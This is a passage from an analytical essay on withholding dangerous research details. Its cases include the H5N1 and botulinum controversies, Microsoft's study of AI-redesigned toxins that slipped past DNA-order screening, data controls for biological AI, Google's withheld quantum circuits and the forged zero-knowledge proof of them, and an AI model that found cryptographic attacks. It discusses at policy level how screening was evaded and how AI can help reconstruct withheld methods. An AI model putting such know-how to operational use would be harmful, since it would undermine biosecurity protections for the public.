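In late March the board met again to consider revised versions. It now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records how the two sides saw Fouchier's paper:

| Question | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could someone misuse it soon? | No. The mutations did not seem to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne | Yes. The modified viruses spread between ferrets and seemed as dangerous as the original |
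| Would it help health laboratories? | Probably. New field evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance | Not soon. The virus might evolve differently in nature, and surveillance was too slow to catch it |
| Would secrecy harm cooperation? | Yes. Other countries might think the United States was hoarding useful information | Cooperation mattered, but the benefits were unlikely to arrive soon |

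The first disagreement was about how dangerous the modified viruses were. Outsiders couldn't easily judge this, because the board had also seen unpublished field data and heard a classified briefing. The second was about how much secrecy would delay defenders. If health laboratories couldn't yet use the mutations, keeping them secret would hardly delay their work.

New information may not fully explain the reversal. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to those who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job. Without such a mechanism, the cuts the board first advised would have kept the details from health laboratories as well as from terrorists, so it had a reason to reconsider even if the danger looked the same as before. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained in a leaked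 letter that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to get the board to change its mind.

According to CIDRAP, the board had heard additional information from Fouchier and advised that even the "full" version of his paper should not include anything that would help someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne.

The US health secretary accepted the advice on April 20, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published its paper on May 2, and *Science* published the other in June. The dispute delayed both papers by months, for health laboratories as well as everyone else.

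### The botulinum sequence

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin in case of an attack. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type it had found in a sample from a sick baby. The available antitoxins didn't work against it in the team's tests. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to release gene sequences, but it let the team withhold this one until someone had developed a treatment.

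Many people admired this. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, had opposed full publication of the flu studies as a member of the NSABB. He said in Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* that the team "did the right thing". Lewis and colleagues later cited the case in their advice on disclosure.

But Arnon had also held on to the bacterium. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reconstructed the events, partly from emails NPR obtained under California's public records law. Federal officials had wanted the live strain to test vaccines and antitoxins against it. In September 2012 an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that he had run out of ways to ask and was ready to "declare defeat" on what might be a serious gap in the country's defences.

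| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2011 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asks for the strain |
| May 2012 | Officials from several federal agencies meet Arnon and ask again |
| October 2013 | The papers appear without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | Government scientists publish the sequence, and the CDC says existing antitoxin works |
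| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their tests |

Other botulinum researchers got neither the strain nor the sequence. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients, because their tests couldn't detect the new toxin without it. He said that when he asked for it, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin objected that nobody else could check whether the toxin was new.

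The unusual botulinum toxin turned out to be a natural hybrid of two known toxins, and the antitoxin in the national stockpile neutralised it. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that CDC tests in mice and other laboratories' tests on nerve cells gave the same result. Susan Maslanka of the CDC, first author of the later study, suggested in CIDRAP's *Study* that the California team might have used an older, weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

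Arnon's team had kept the sequence secret because no antitoxin seemed to work. One did, but nobody else could discover this without the strain. Once the CDC had the strain, it found out in less than a year. If it had received the strain when it first asked, it could probably have corrected the mistake before the papers came out. This is comparable to publishing a software advisory before the vendor has a copy of the faulty product.

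The journal's editors thought they had official backing, and their commentary reported that a government committee had approved the manuscripts. But *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014), written on behalf of the US health department, said that officials had not seen the manuscripts and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department later admitted wrongly telling the media that federal agencies were behind the decision. The editors said they had expected Arnon to share the strain and data with reputable scientists, but he didn't.

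One of the journal's reviewers had suggested that the team instead wait a year or two and publish everything once there was a treatment. The reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the paper had little value without it. Fouchier, who had by then published his flu paper, also asked why the team couldn't wait. The department replied that even limited information would help doctors diagnose and treat botulism. This seems doubtful, since laboratories learned from the paper that the new toxin existed but not how to recognise it, and everyone else learned that no treatment would stop it.

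Keim took a middle view. He approved of removing the sequence from the public paper, but thought the team could have shared it confidentially under contract and sent out the strain sooner. Instead, other scientists had to sequence the strain again. To stop scientists from using secrecy to hold back their rivals, he proposed having a third party with no stake in the research handle such data, or requiring their release by a deadline.

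### What a reader can do with the text

Rummel also doubted that anyone could make a dangerous weapon from the sequence alone. Two books on biological weapons support this kind of doubt more broadly, arguing that laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people mostly pick up at the bench from someone who already has it. A beginner can learn the steps from a written protocol, but not how a successful attempt looks or feels. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) draws partly on interviews with the scientists who assembled poliovirus from its published sequence. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines past weapons programmes, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon.

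If they are right, a published method helps an attacker less in biology than in software. Withholding the method also protects less, since most would-be attackers couldn't have used it. And if the Geneva group was right, experts can fill in the gaps themselves. Cutting the methods from a paper then mainly slows people who could follow a published method but couldn't work it out on their own. There may not be many of them, but with a pandemic virus even a few would be a serious worry.

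AI models may help beginners with what papers leave out. Someone whose experiment has failed can describe it to a model and ask what went wrong. Götting and colleagues tested models on this kind of advice in *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), using questions about practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialties. The best model scored about 44%.

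Good advice doesn't guarantee good laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted harmless tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models and the internet and others with only the internet. Only about one in twenty in either group completed the core tasks, with no clear difference between the groups, though those with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. This supports Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, at least for the models of mid-2025. Current models are much stronger and may give better guidance. AI developers also run biological tests on their own models before release.

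Better coaching makes it riskier to publish a full method, because more people can follow it. It also makes leaving the method out less effective, because a model can help reconstruct it. Which effect is larger probably depends on what is missing. A model should be able to supply a standard technique, like those in the H5N1 papers, much more easily than a new measurement that exists nowhere else. Rummel could not have worked out the botulinum sequence from expertise alone, because he needed either the data or the strain.

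This is a reason to think about methods and data separately. Withheld data may stay secret for longer than withheld methods, but health laboratories can't reconstruct the data either.

### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen each order for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software missed it. They generated thousands of variants on a computer and had DNA companies screen them, and nearly all passed. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

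The researchers brought an early paper to a workshop that October. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. Horvitz asked Microsoft's security staff how they handled zero-days, and the team adopted a form of coordinated disclosure. The team worked confidentially with DNA companies, screening providers and other partners for ten months to test and improve the software, and postponed publication until the improved versions were in wide use. Those versions caught almost all of the variants that seemed most hazardous.

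During this period the team had to decide whom it could safely tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes the team's rule, which was to include anyone who had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening programs, compared keeping the secret from such people to putting up a door after they had already come in. Their rebuild time is close to zero, so secrecy gains nothing against them, and they may be able to help. The rule doesn't account for their intentions, though, so the team still had to trust the people it told.

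The team then consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. The team first sent *Science* a cautious version, which the journal rejected because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz wasn't surprised, because the team wanted to keep the wrong people from reproducing it.

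*Science* published the paper on October 2, 2025, after the team had arranged for qualified researchers to get access to the withheld material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the system. The team sorted its data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers who want restricted material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Restricted material can become public when its risk falls. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

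This answers most of the questions that the Geneva group couldn't answer in 2012. There is an organisation willing to do the work, a procedure for deciding who gets access, and money to keep it going. It also partly follows Keim's advice, though IBBIS isn't a complete outsider, because one of its staff contributed to the project and Microsoft funds the scheme.

The case was also easier than H5N1. Defenders already had their fix when the paper came out, so a slow decision by the committee would mostly inconvenience researchers. The people who needed the data most urgently had taken part in the project and didn't have to apply. The IBBIS scheme hasn't had to handle an outbreak, in which hundreds of laboratories might need restricted data within days, some of them in countries whose governments distrust one another.

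It is also unclear how well the system works for the researchers it was meant to serve, because there seems to be no public count of how many have applied, how many IBBIS has approved, or how long they waited. If hardly anyone has been approved, the paper is much less reproducible than *Science* intended. If nearly everyone has, keeping the withheld details secret depends on every recipient being careful. IBBIS could publish these totals without naming anyone or revealing anything sensitive.

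The protection also depends on how easily an outsider could rebuild the missing software. The team used AI design tools that anyone can download, so a specialist might need little more than the published idea. Coding agents may extend this ability to others. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2026, describes ReproBAIT, a test of whether agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited public information. AISI built the test with the research organisation SecureBio, and points out that successful rebuilding could undermine controls on who may use such tools. Rebuilding software takes no laboratory skills, so tacit knowledge protects the missing software less than it protects a laboratory method.

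### Keeping data from AI models

A biology paper may also end up as training data. A model trained on a list of mutations that is useless to a beginner could still learn which changes make a virus more dangerous, and reveal them to people who never read the paper. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) responds to this risk by proposing five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The great majority of biological data would remain open at the lowest level. Controls would tighten for a small class of new data, chiefly measurements that link changes in a pathogen to properties such as how easily it spreads.

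The mutations in the H5N1 papers are close to the kind of data the proposal covers. Under such a scheme, a paper could describe the finding, and approved scientists could work with the measurements in a controlled database. Health laboratories would face the same problem as in 2012 unless they got access quickly, so the scheme would need something like the IBBIS committee on a much larger scale.

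Some developers of biological AI models already leave dangerous data out of training, even when those data are public. AISI tested this on protein models that anyone can download and modify. Its paper, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), reports that the filtering weakened the targeted ability while largely sparing others, but that further training could sometimes undo the effect. This strengthens the case for controlling new data at the source, although that comes too late for data that are already public. If the missing data are freely available, someone can download them and train the model on them; otherwise, that person first has to find a substitute.

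### Where US policy stands

After the H5N1 dispute, US policy focused on which experiments to fund. The board had said that the manuscript stage was far too late to discover a problem. Under a policy released during its March 2012 meeting, federal agencies had to look for risks in proposed research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Scientists had already agreed to pause experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

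Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes the policies that followed. In 2013 the health department set seven conditions for funding research that might make H5N1 spread between mammals. One was that researchers expected to share the results broadly. A project whose methods had to stay secret would therefore have had trouble qualifying, which makes sense if the public benefit depends on other laboratories using the results. After safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House halted funding for some flu and coronavirus experiments in 2014. New review rules followed in 2017 and a broader policy in May 2024.

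Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping another of the 2013 conditions, which required that nature could plausibly produce the virus. Without that condition, an agency might fund the creation of a pathogen that would otherwise probably never have threatened anyone. The policy also covers only government-funded research, so it probably would not have applied to Microsoft's study or to similar work by any other company.

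In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The order also required the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That October, Atanda and colleagues still listed the order as the current policy. They also cited a complaint that the NSABB was originally meant to advise on difficult experiments on request, but officials rarely consulted it and it stopped offering this advice after the H5N1 dispute.

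None of this tells an author which paragraph to cut. The RAND guidelines that Atanda and colleagues proposed come closer. Researchers fill in forms before and during a project and again before publication. They score the likelihood and the severity of misuse from 1 to 5, and the two scores place the work in one of four groups:

| Risk | What RAND would do |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
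| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without the hazardous methods or data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Don't do the research |

The threshold for cutting methods is fairly low. In RAND's example, a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 are enough to put a study in the intermediate group. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix also handles rare disasters badly, because a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance can get the same score. They recommend separate calculations for unlikely but very severe harms.

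A more basic problem is that the scores measure only the risk of misuse. The forms include questions about benefits, which managers are supposed to weigh before deciding. But the botulinum paper would fall in the same box of the matrix whether or not the CDC had the strain. Adding a question about who needs the missing material, and whether they already have it, would have exposed the problem before publication.

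The third group, in which only selected people see the results, also still needs a reliable way to share them. One expert RAND consulted warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even when officials are supposed to pass it only to those who need it.

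## Withholding a cryptanalytic result and proving that it exists

A cryptanalyst who withholds the method often has no other evidence to show, unlike a biologist who withholds a sequence but can still publish evidence such as test results. For most of the field's history, people who broke a cipher therefore either published everything or said nothing, and the few attempts at partial disclosure did not last long.

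### Three older secrets

Differential cryptanalysis is a general technique for attacking ciphers that scramble data in repeated rounds. IBM researchers knew about it by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), and they built DES to resist it. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept the technique secret, along with the reasons for some of its design choices. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had already known about it, and explained that publishing it would have weakened the American lead in cryptography.

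The secret lasted about 16 years, probably because IBM announced nothing and few people outside governments studied ciphers. The secrecy did little harm to users of DES, since DES already resisted the attack. It did more harm to designers elsewhere, because the technique broke several of their ciphers, including the Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987. The unexplained design choices also led critics to suspect for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in DES.

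Megamos Crypto was a secret cipher in the chips that stop a car from starting without the right key. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege found serious weaknesses in it and told the chip's manufacturer in late 2012, about nine months before they planned to publish. Volkswagen and the defence company Thales went to the High Court in London, which blocked publication in June 2013. The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

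During those two years, a car thief with the researchers' skills could have recovered the cipher as they had, from software for a locksmiths' device that had been online since 2009. The injunction probably slowed less skilled thieves. But the chips in millions of cars were never likely to be replaced in two years, and the court case drew worldwide attention to the cars' problem.

The handling of the ROCA flaw in 2017 is closer to modern partial disclosure. The flaw affected RSA encryption keys generated by Infineon chips in identity cards, laptops and security tokens. The researchers told Infineon in February and announced the flaw in October. They published a tool for recognising weak keys but held back the attack until a conference about two weeks later. Daniel J. Bernstein and Tanja Lange reconstructed an attack from the announcement before the paper came out, and later wrote up their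 work as a case study in how quickly this could be done.

The tool for testing keys helped defenders, but anyone could read its code and see what was unusual about the weak keys. Estonia had about 750,000 affected identity cards and suspended their certificates only in early November. It needed months, so a two-week delay that experts could cut short was of limited use.

### Google's withheld circuits

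Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the web rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. Each user has a public key and a private key, and an ordinary computer has no practical way to work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Organisations are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such attacks, and they need to know how large a quantum computer would have to be to break elliptic-curve keys.

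At the end of March 2026, researchers at Google and three other institutions published a much lower estimate of the quantum computing resources needed to attack the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimate in logical qubits, which are reliable units of quantum memory built from many unreliable physical ones, and Toffoli gates, which are operations that largely determine how long a computation takes. One of the researchers' two designs needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needed at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits.

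They estimated that either design would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous figure, on a vastly larger version of hardware like Google's. The computation would take 18 or 23 minutes, depending on the design. An attacker could do half of it in advance, leaving 9 or 12 minutes of work that depends on the victim's key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to redirect one before it went through.

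The researchers published these totals, their hardware assumptions and a long discussion of what cryptocurrencies should do, but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of quantum operations. Google's team had published such details before, including for attacks on RSA, but now thought it "prudent to stop publishing details of improved quantum cryptanalysis". They pointed out that ordinary software embargoes last a few months, but are often longer when a flaw is hard to fix. Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography will take years, and some of it may never be replaced. As many as 2.3 million bitcoins are in vulnerable accounts that appear dormant, and if the owners have lost their keys, nobody can move the coins to safety.

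They didn't want to keep the totals secret as well, because people who overestimate how much computing an attack needs may put off preparing for it. But they worried about publishing totals without evidence. A cryptocurrency depends on public confidence, so a frightening number that nobody could check might do damage even if it was wrong. In their announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had "engaged with the U.S. government" and urged other research teams to disclose in the same way.

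Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, gave a more complicated account in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). He had found it about a year earlier and expected to publish it as usual, but for the first time he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He thought it unlikely, but more than 10% likely, that someone would build a machine able to run the attack within years. If that happened, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. The compromise was to publish a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits existed. Gidney agreed readily because he had always wanted to publish such a proof.

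### What the proof showed

Many cryptanalysts can prove a break without special tools. For example, someone who claims they can forge signatures can forge one on a message that a sceptic chooses. Google couldn't prove its result this way because no quantum computer was big enough to run its circuits.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still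 doesn't know which is red.

For their proof, Google's researchers wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, tests it on 9,024 sums and counts its qubits and gates. They ran the program on their own circuits inside software that produces a short certificate along with the result. Anyone can check the certificate without communicating with Google. It is supposed to show that this exact program ran on some circuit and that the circuit passed. The program derived its test sums from the circuit itself, so Google could not choose easy sums and then build a circuit that handled only those.

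An ordinary computer can run these tests because the secret part of the attack is just arithmetic. The circuits carry out point addition, a kind of sum that Shor's algorithm repeats 28 times in this attack. These sums make up most of the attack's computation. The algorithm still works if a few of them come out wrong. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would have had less than one chance in 10<sup>39</sup> of passing all 9,024 tests.

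The proof covered only part of what Google announced:

| Claim | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Google has circuits of the stated size for one point addition | The proof |
| They are right at least 99% of the time | The proof |
| A full attack needs at most 70 or 90 million Toffoli gates | The proof, plus standard published methods for the rest of the algorithm |
| It would run in minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits | Assumptions about hardware that nobody has built |

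In *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, the consultancy Symbolic Software objected that outsiders could confirm Google's claim but couldn't look for mistakes in the wider design or for further savings. It trusted the team but worried about the precedent, because less careful people might also ask the public to accept a proof instead of the evidence. It still advised its clients to build new systems with post-quantum cryptography, since the extra engineering from moving too early would do less harm than having keys stolen after moving too late.

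Some cryptographers were more skeptical. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Simon (2026) asked a post-quantum cryptography mailing list whether anyone had independently reviewed the result, and was usually doubtful about attacks whose details were withheld. Marin Ivezic, a consultant, replied that for this type of claim the proof was arguably stronger than peer review. Jeffrey Burdges called the proof a cute way to generate buzz and gain time for more papers. Burdges thought there was "clearly no responsible disclosure concern", because a government hacking group could always hire people to reproduce the work.

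### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits produced its own proof, which appeared to beat Google's on every measure. According to this proof, the company's circuit used fewer qubits than either of Google's circuits, fewer than half as many operations in total, and no Toffoli gates. A real circuit of this kind must use Toffoli gates, and this one actually used almost six million.

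Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that Keegan Ryan found bugs in the program that tested the circuits. The bugs let a specially prepared circuit hide its most resource-intensive operations from the operation counter and break rules that any quantum computer has to obey. The cryptography behind the certificate correctly certified that the program had run and reported success, but the program was wrong. Google fixed the bugs and issued a new proof in mid-April.

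Google's scientific claim survived because the forgery showed only that someone could have produced a valid proof without a good circuit, not that Google had. Google's circuits passed the repaired tests. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits had not changed between the two versions, and others can partly check this against the fingerprints Google published in March. Until the repair, though, the proof was much weaker evidence than it seemed, and readers were unknowingly relying on the researchers' reputations.

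Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published the testing program with good instructions. So a publisher who withholds an attack should still publish everything outsiders need to check the proof. Trail of Bits also pointed out that such a proof requires readers to trust compilers, programming languages and proof software instead of scientific experts. Readers who can't judge a quantum circuit probably can't judge these tools either.

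### The circuits rebuilt

Google's secret lasted about two months. On June 1, André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, released *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He published the design and the code, following the field's usual practice of making results fully reproducible, and declined to discuss Google's reasons for doing otherwise. The forgery in April had revealed nothing about Google's circuits, so the algorithm stayed secret for longer than the few days that Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

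Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. He hadn't expected the result to stay secret through the end of the year, because his team had published the key idea a few months before the announcement, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read both papers could make the connection. He wrote that keeping one result secret means keeping related results secret too, which the team had already failed to do.

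He thought that such proofs would fail even without this mistake, for three reasons:

- Refusing to share a solution draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find one. The statistician George Dantzig once solved two open problems because he thought they were homework.
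- The proof shows criminals or hostile governments whom to threaten. Once suitable quantum computers exist, it would be idiotic to announce that you alone know how to make attacks much cheaper.

His verdict was that the benefits were "negligible" and that researchers "should just publish openly".

The first two reasons explain why the secret was short-lived, but they don't show that the proof did harm. Open publication would also have drawn attention, and it would have given readers the solution immediately. Only silence would have avoided both problems, but it would have left planners with estimates that were far too high. The danger of coercion is a real disadvantage compared with open publication, since nobody needs to threaten a researcher for something anyone can download, but in 2026 that danger was still remote.

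There is a fourth reason, which Gidney did not give. To make its claim checkable, Google had to publish a program that anyone can use to test whether a circuit works and measure the resources it needs. According to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*, the organisers of a public contest called ECDSA.Fail used the same program to check entries. This made the problem well suited to AI agents, which could change a circuit, read the new score and try again thousands of times.

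More than a hundred people took part, most of them with AI agents. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, measured progress by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates. By July 26 the best entry scored less than half of Google's figure. The contest's rules made the task a little easier than the one Google had solved, but a version adapted to the full algorithm still beat both of Google's circuits. Here are the figures for one point addition, including the table lookups that the full attack needs:

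| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Published? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, fewest qubits (March) | 1,191 | 2.9 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates (March) | 1,441 | 2.3 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits (June) | 1,208 | 2.6 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates (June) | 1,462 | 2.1 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, adapted version (July) | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |
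| *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic* (September) | 1,419 | 1.4 million | Yes |

The comparison is approximate because Google gave upper limits, so its circuits may need slightly fewer resources than stated, and because the teams counted and tested in different ways. The September design comes from *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026). In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described an open circuit with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's gate limit. The least resource-intensive complete attack listed in November in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) needed 1,380 qubits and 28 million Toffoli gates, or 40% of the lower of Google's gate limits.

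Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote the March paper with Google and later helped to write the report on the contest. EtherWorld says that in June he called the March proof "academic censorship with ZK" (zero-knowledge). It also says that Google's mention of the US government had raised questions about national security. None of the published accounts shows that officials asked Google to withhold anything.

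### Did the secret do any good?

Google's decision to withhold the circuits can reasonably be defended because it caused little or no delay for people planning to replace their cryptography. They don't need the circuits. They mainly need to know how large a machine would threaten them, and they got those estimates in March. Symbolic Software changed its advice based on the estimates while its staff were still complaining that they couldn't inspect the evidence.

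The secret also harmed no one when it became public, because no quantum computer could run the attack. Bischoff put the record in July 2026 at just under 100 logical qubits, and even the smallest practical design needs around 900.

But the lack of a machine also means that the nine weeks of secrecy protected nobody. In the calculation with F, H and R, rebuild time matters only if attackers could have used the method during it. Google's secret could have slowed an attacker only if it had lasted until someone built the machine. Drake guessed in June that there was a 10% chance of this happening by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2032. On those dates, the secret would have had to last four to six years, much longer than a secret that only has to last until next month's patch.

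The proof was more useful than the secrecy. It gave people a reason to believe a surprising number two months before anyone could check it independently, though for the first two weeks that reason was weaker than they thought. Publishing the circuits would have given them a better reason. Ivezic, who had defended the proof on the mailing list in April, wrote in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that Schrottenloher had given planners what they had needed since March, and agreed with Gidney that researchers should publish openly.

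Open work also improved the estimate. Babbush and colleagues had warned that people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may wait too long. By that argument, planners are better off knowing that the requirement has fallen by more than half since March. But a future attacker can also download a better design than the one Google withheld. Long and colleagues stress that their circuits aren't an executable attack, since they leave out error correction and much else, but most of those missing parts are public too.

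Two months may be an unusually short time for a withheld result to stay secret. Google's earlier paper had revealed the main idea, and Schrottenloher was one of the few people best placed to use it, having recently co-written another record-setting paper on the same problem. A result that did not build on published work might stay secret longer. But AI agents now do much of the searching, so expecting it to stay secret for years would be optimistic.

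### Publishing the whole attack

In July 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published full technical papers on two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, alongside *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

One attack was on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that had passed two rounds of review in a competition run by the US standards institute NIST. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cuts the work needed to recover a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

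The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for protecting data. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. The model made the best attack on a version with seven of the ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical, since the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages.

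Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and announced it on NIST's public mailing list when it released the papers on July 28. It also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It released a record of the model's reasoning about AES and code that demonstrates the HAWK attack.

Anthropic emphasised that neither attack affected any system in use. It did not explicitly give this as its reason for publishing everything, but it is a good reason. Withholding the method would have protected nobody, and NIST and HAWK's designers needed the method to decide whether HAWK was worth repairing. The competition is meant to find such flaws before adoption. Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model breaks something that people rely on.

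The two attacks also differed in how easily outsiders could check them. Anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is too large to run. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. Anthropic also mentioned attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, without giving the methods. For LEA, it said it wanted to understand the results better before publishing them. That disclosure is partial because the work is unfinished, and Anthropic didn't have to claim that the missing details were dangerous.

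Anthropic found a new quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards that organisations are already adopting. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such findings, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic showed the results to several of its members on November 16. Anthropic published the papers on November 30.

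The secret began to leak within those two weeks. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, wrote on his blog that he had heard of a breakthrough, and hundreds of people on social media accused him of spreading rumours. One person who had been briefed posted a hash commitment to the paper's title, and someone else used AI to help work out the title. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as the rumours started, since the attack posed no imminent threat. He had also heard rumours of much worse attacks, which he could neither confirm nor dismiss.

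The full paper made the result look less alarming. Before reading it, Aaronson wrote that the problems behind the standards could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. Afterwards, he noted in an update that the computation the attack needs also rises steeply with a second measure of the problem's size, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can slow that growth (quoted in Tsai, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, 2026). CIRG found that, against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. It advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Keegan Ryan gave the same reassurance in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), as did the trade press in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay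 attention* (Otto, 2026).

Google and Anthropic both found quantum attacks on cryptography in real use when no machine could run them. Google had more reason to be cautious, because its attack would work on one of the first large quantum computers, while Anthropic's would need a machine beyond anything now imaginable. That difference may shrink, because CIRG expects others to improve Anthropic's attack soon, though perhaps not in ways that threaten the standards. Because Anthropic's method is public, the people who choose new standards can follow those improvements as they happen.

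## Choosing who sees the full version and when it comes out

Most withheld details eventually become public, so a publisher also has to decide when to release them and who may see them earlier. Software researchers have the most experience with this. In November 2026, within three days of each other, Google and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines.

### Project Zero's rule

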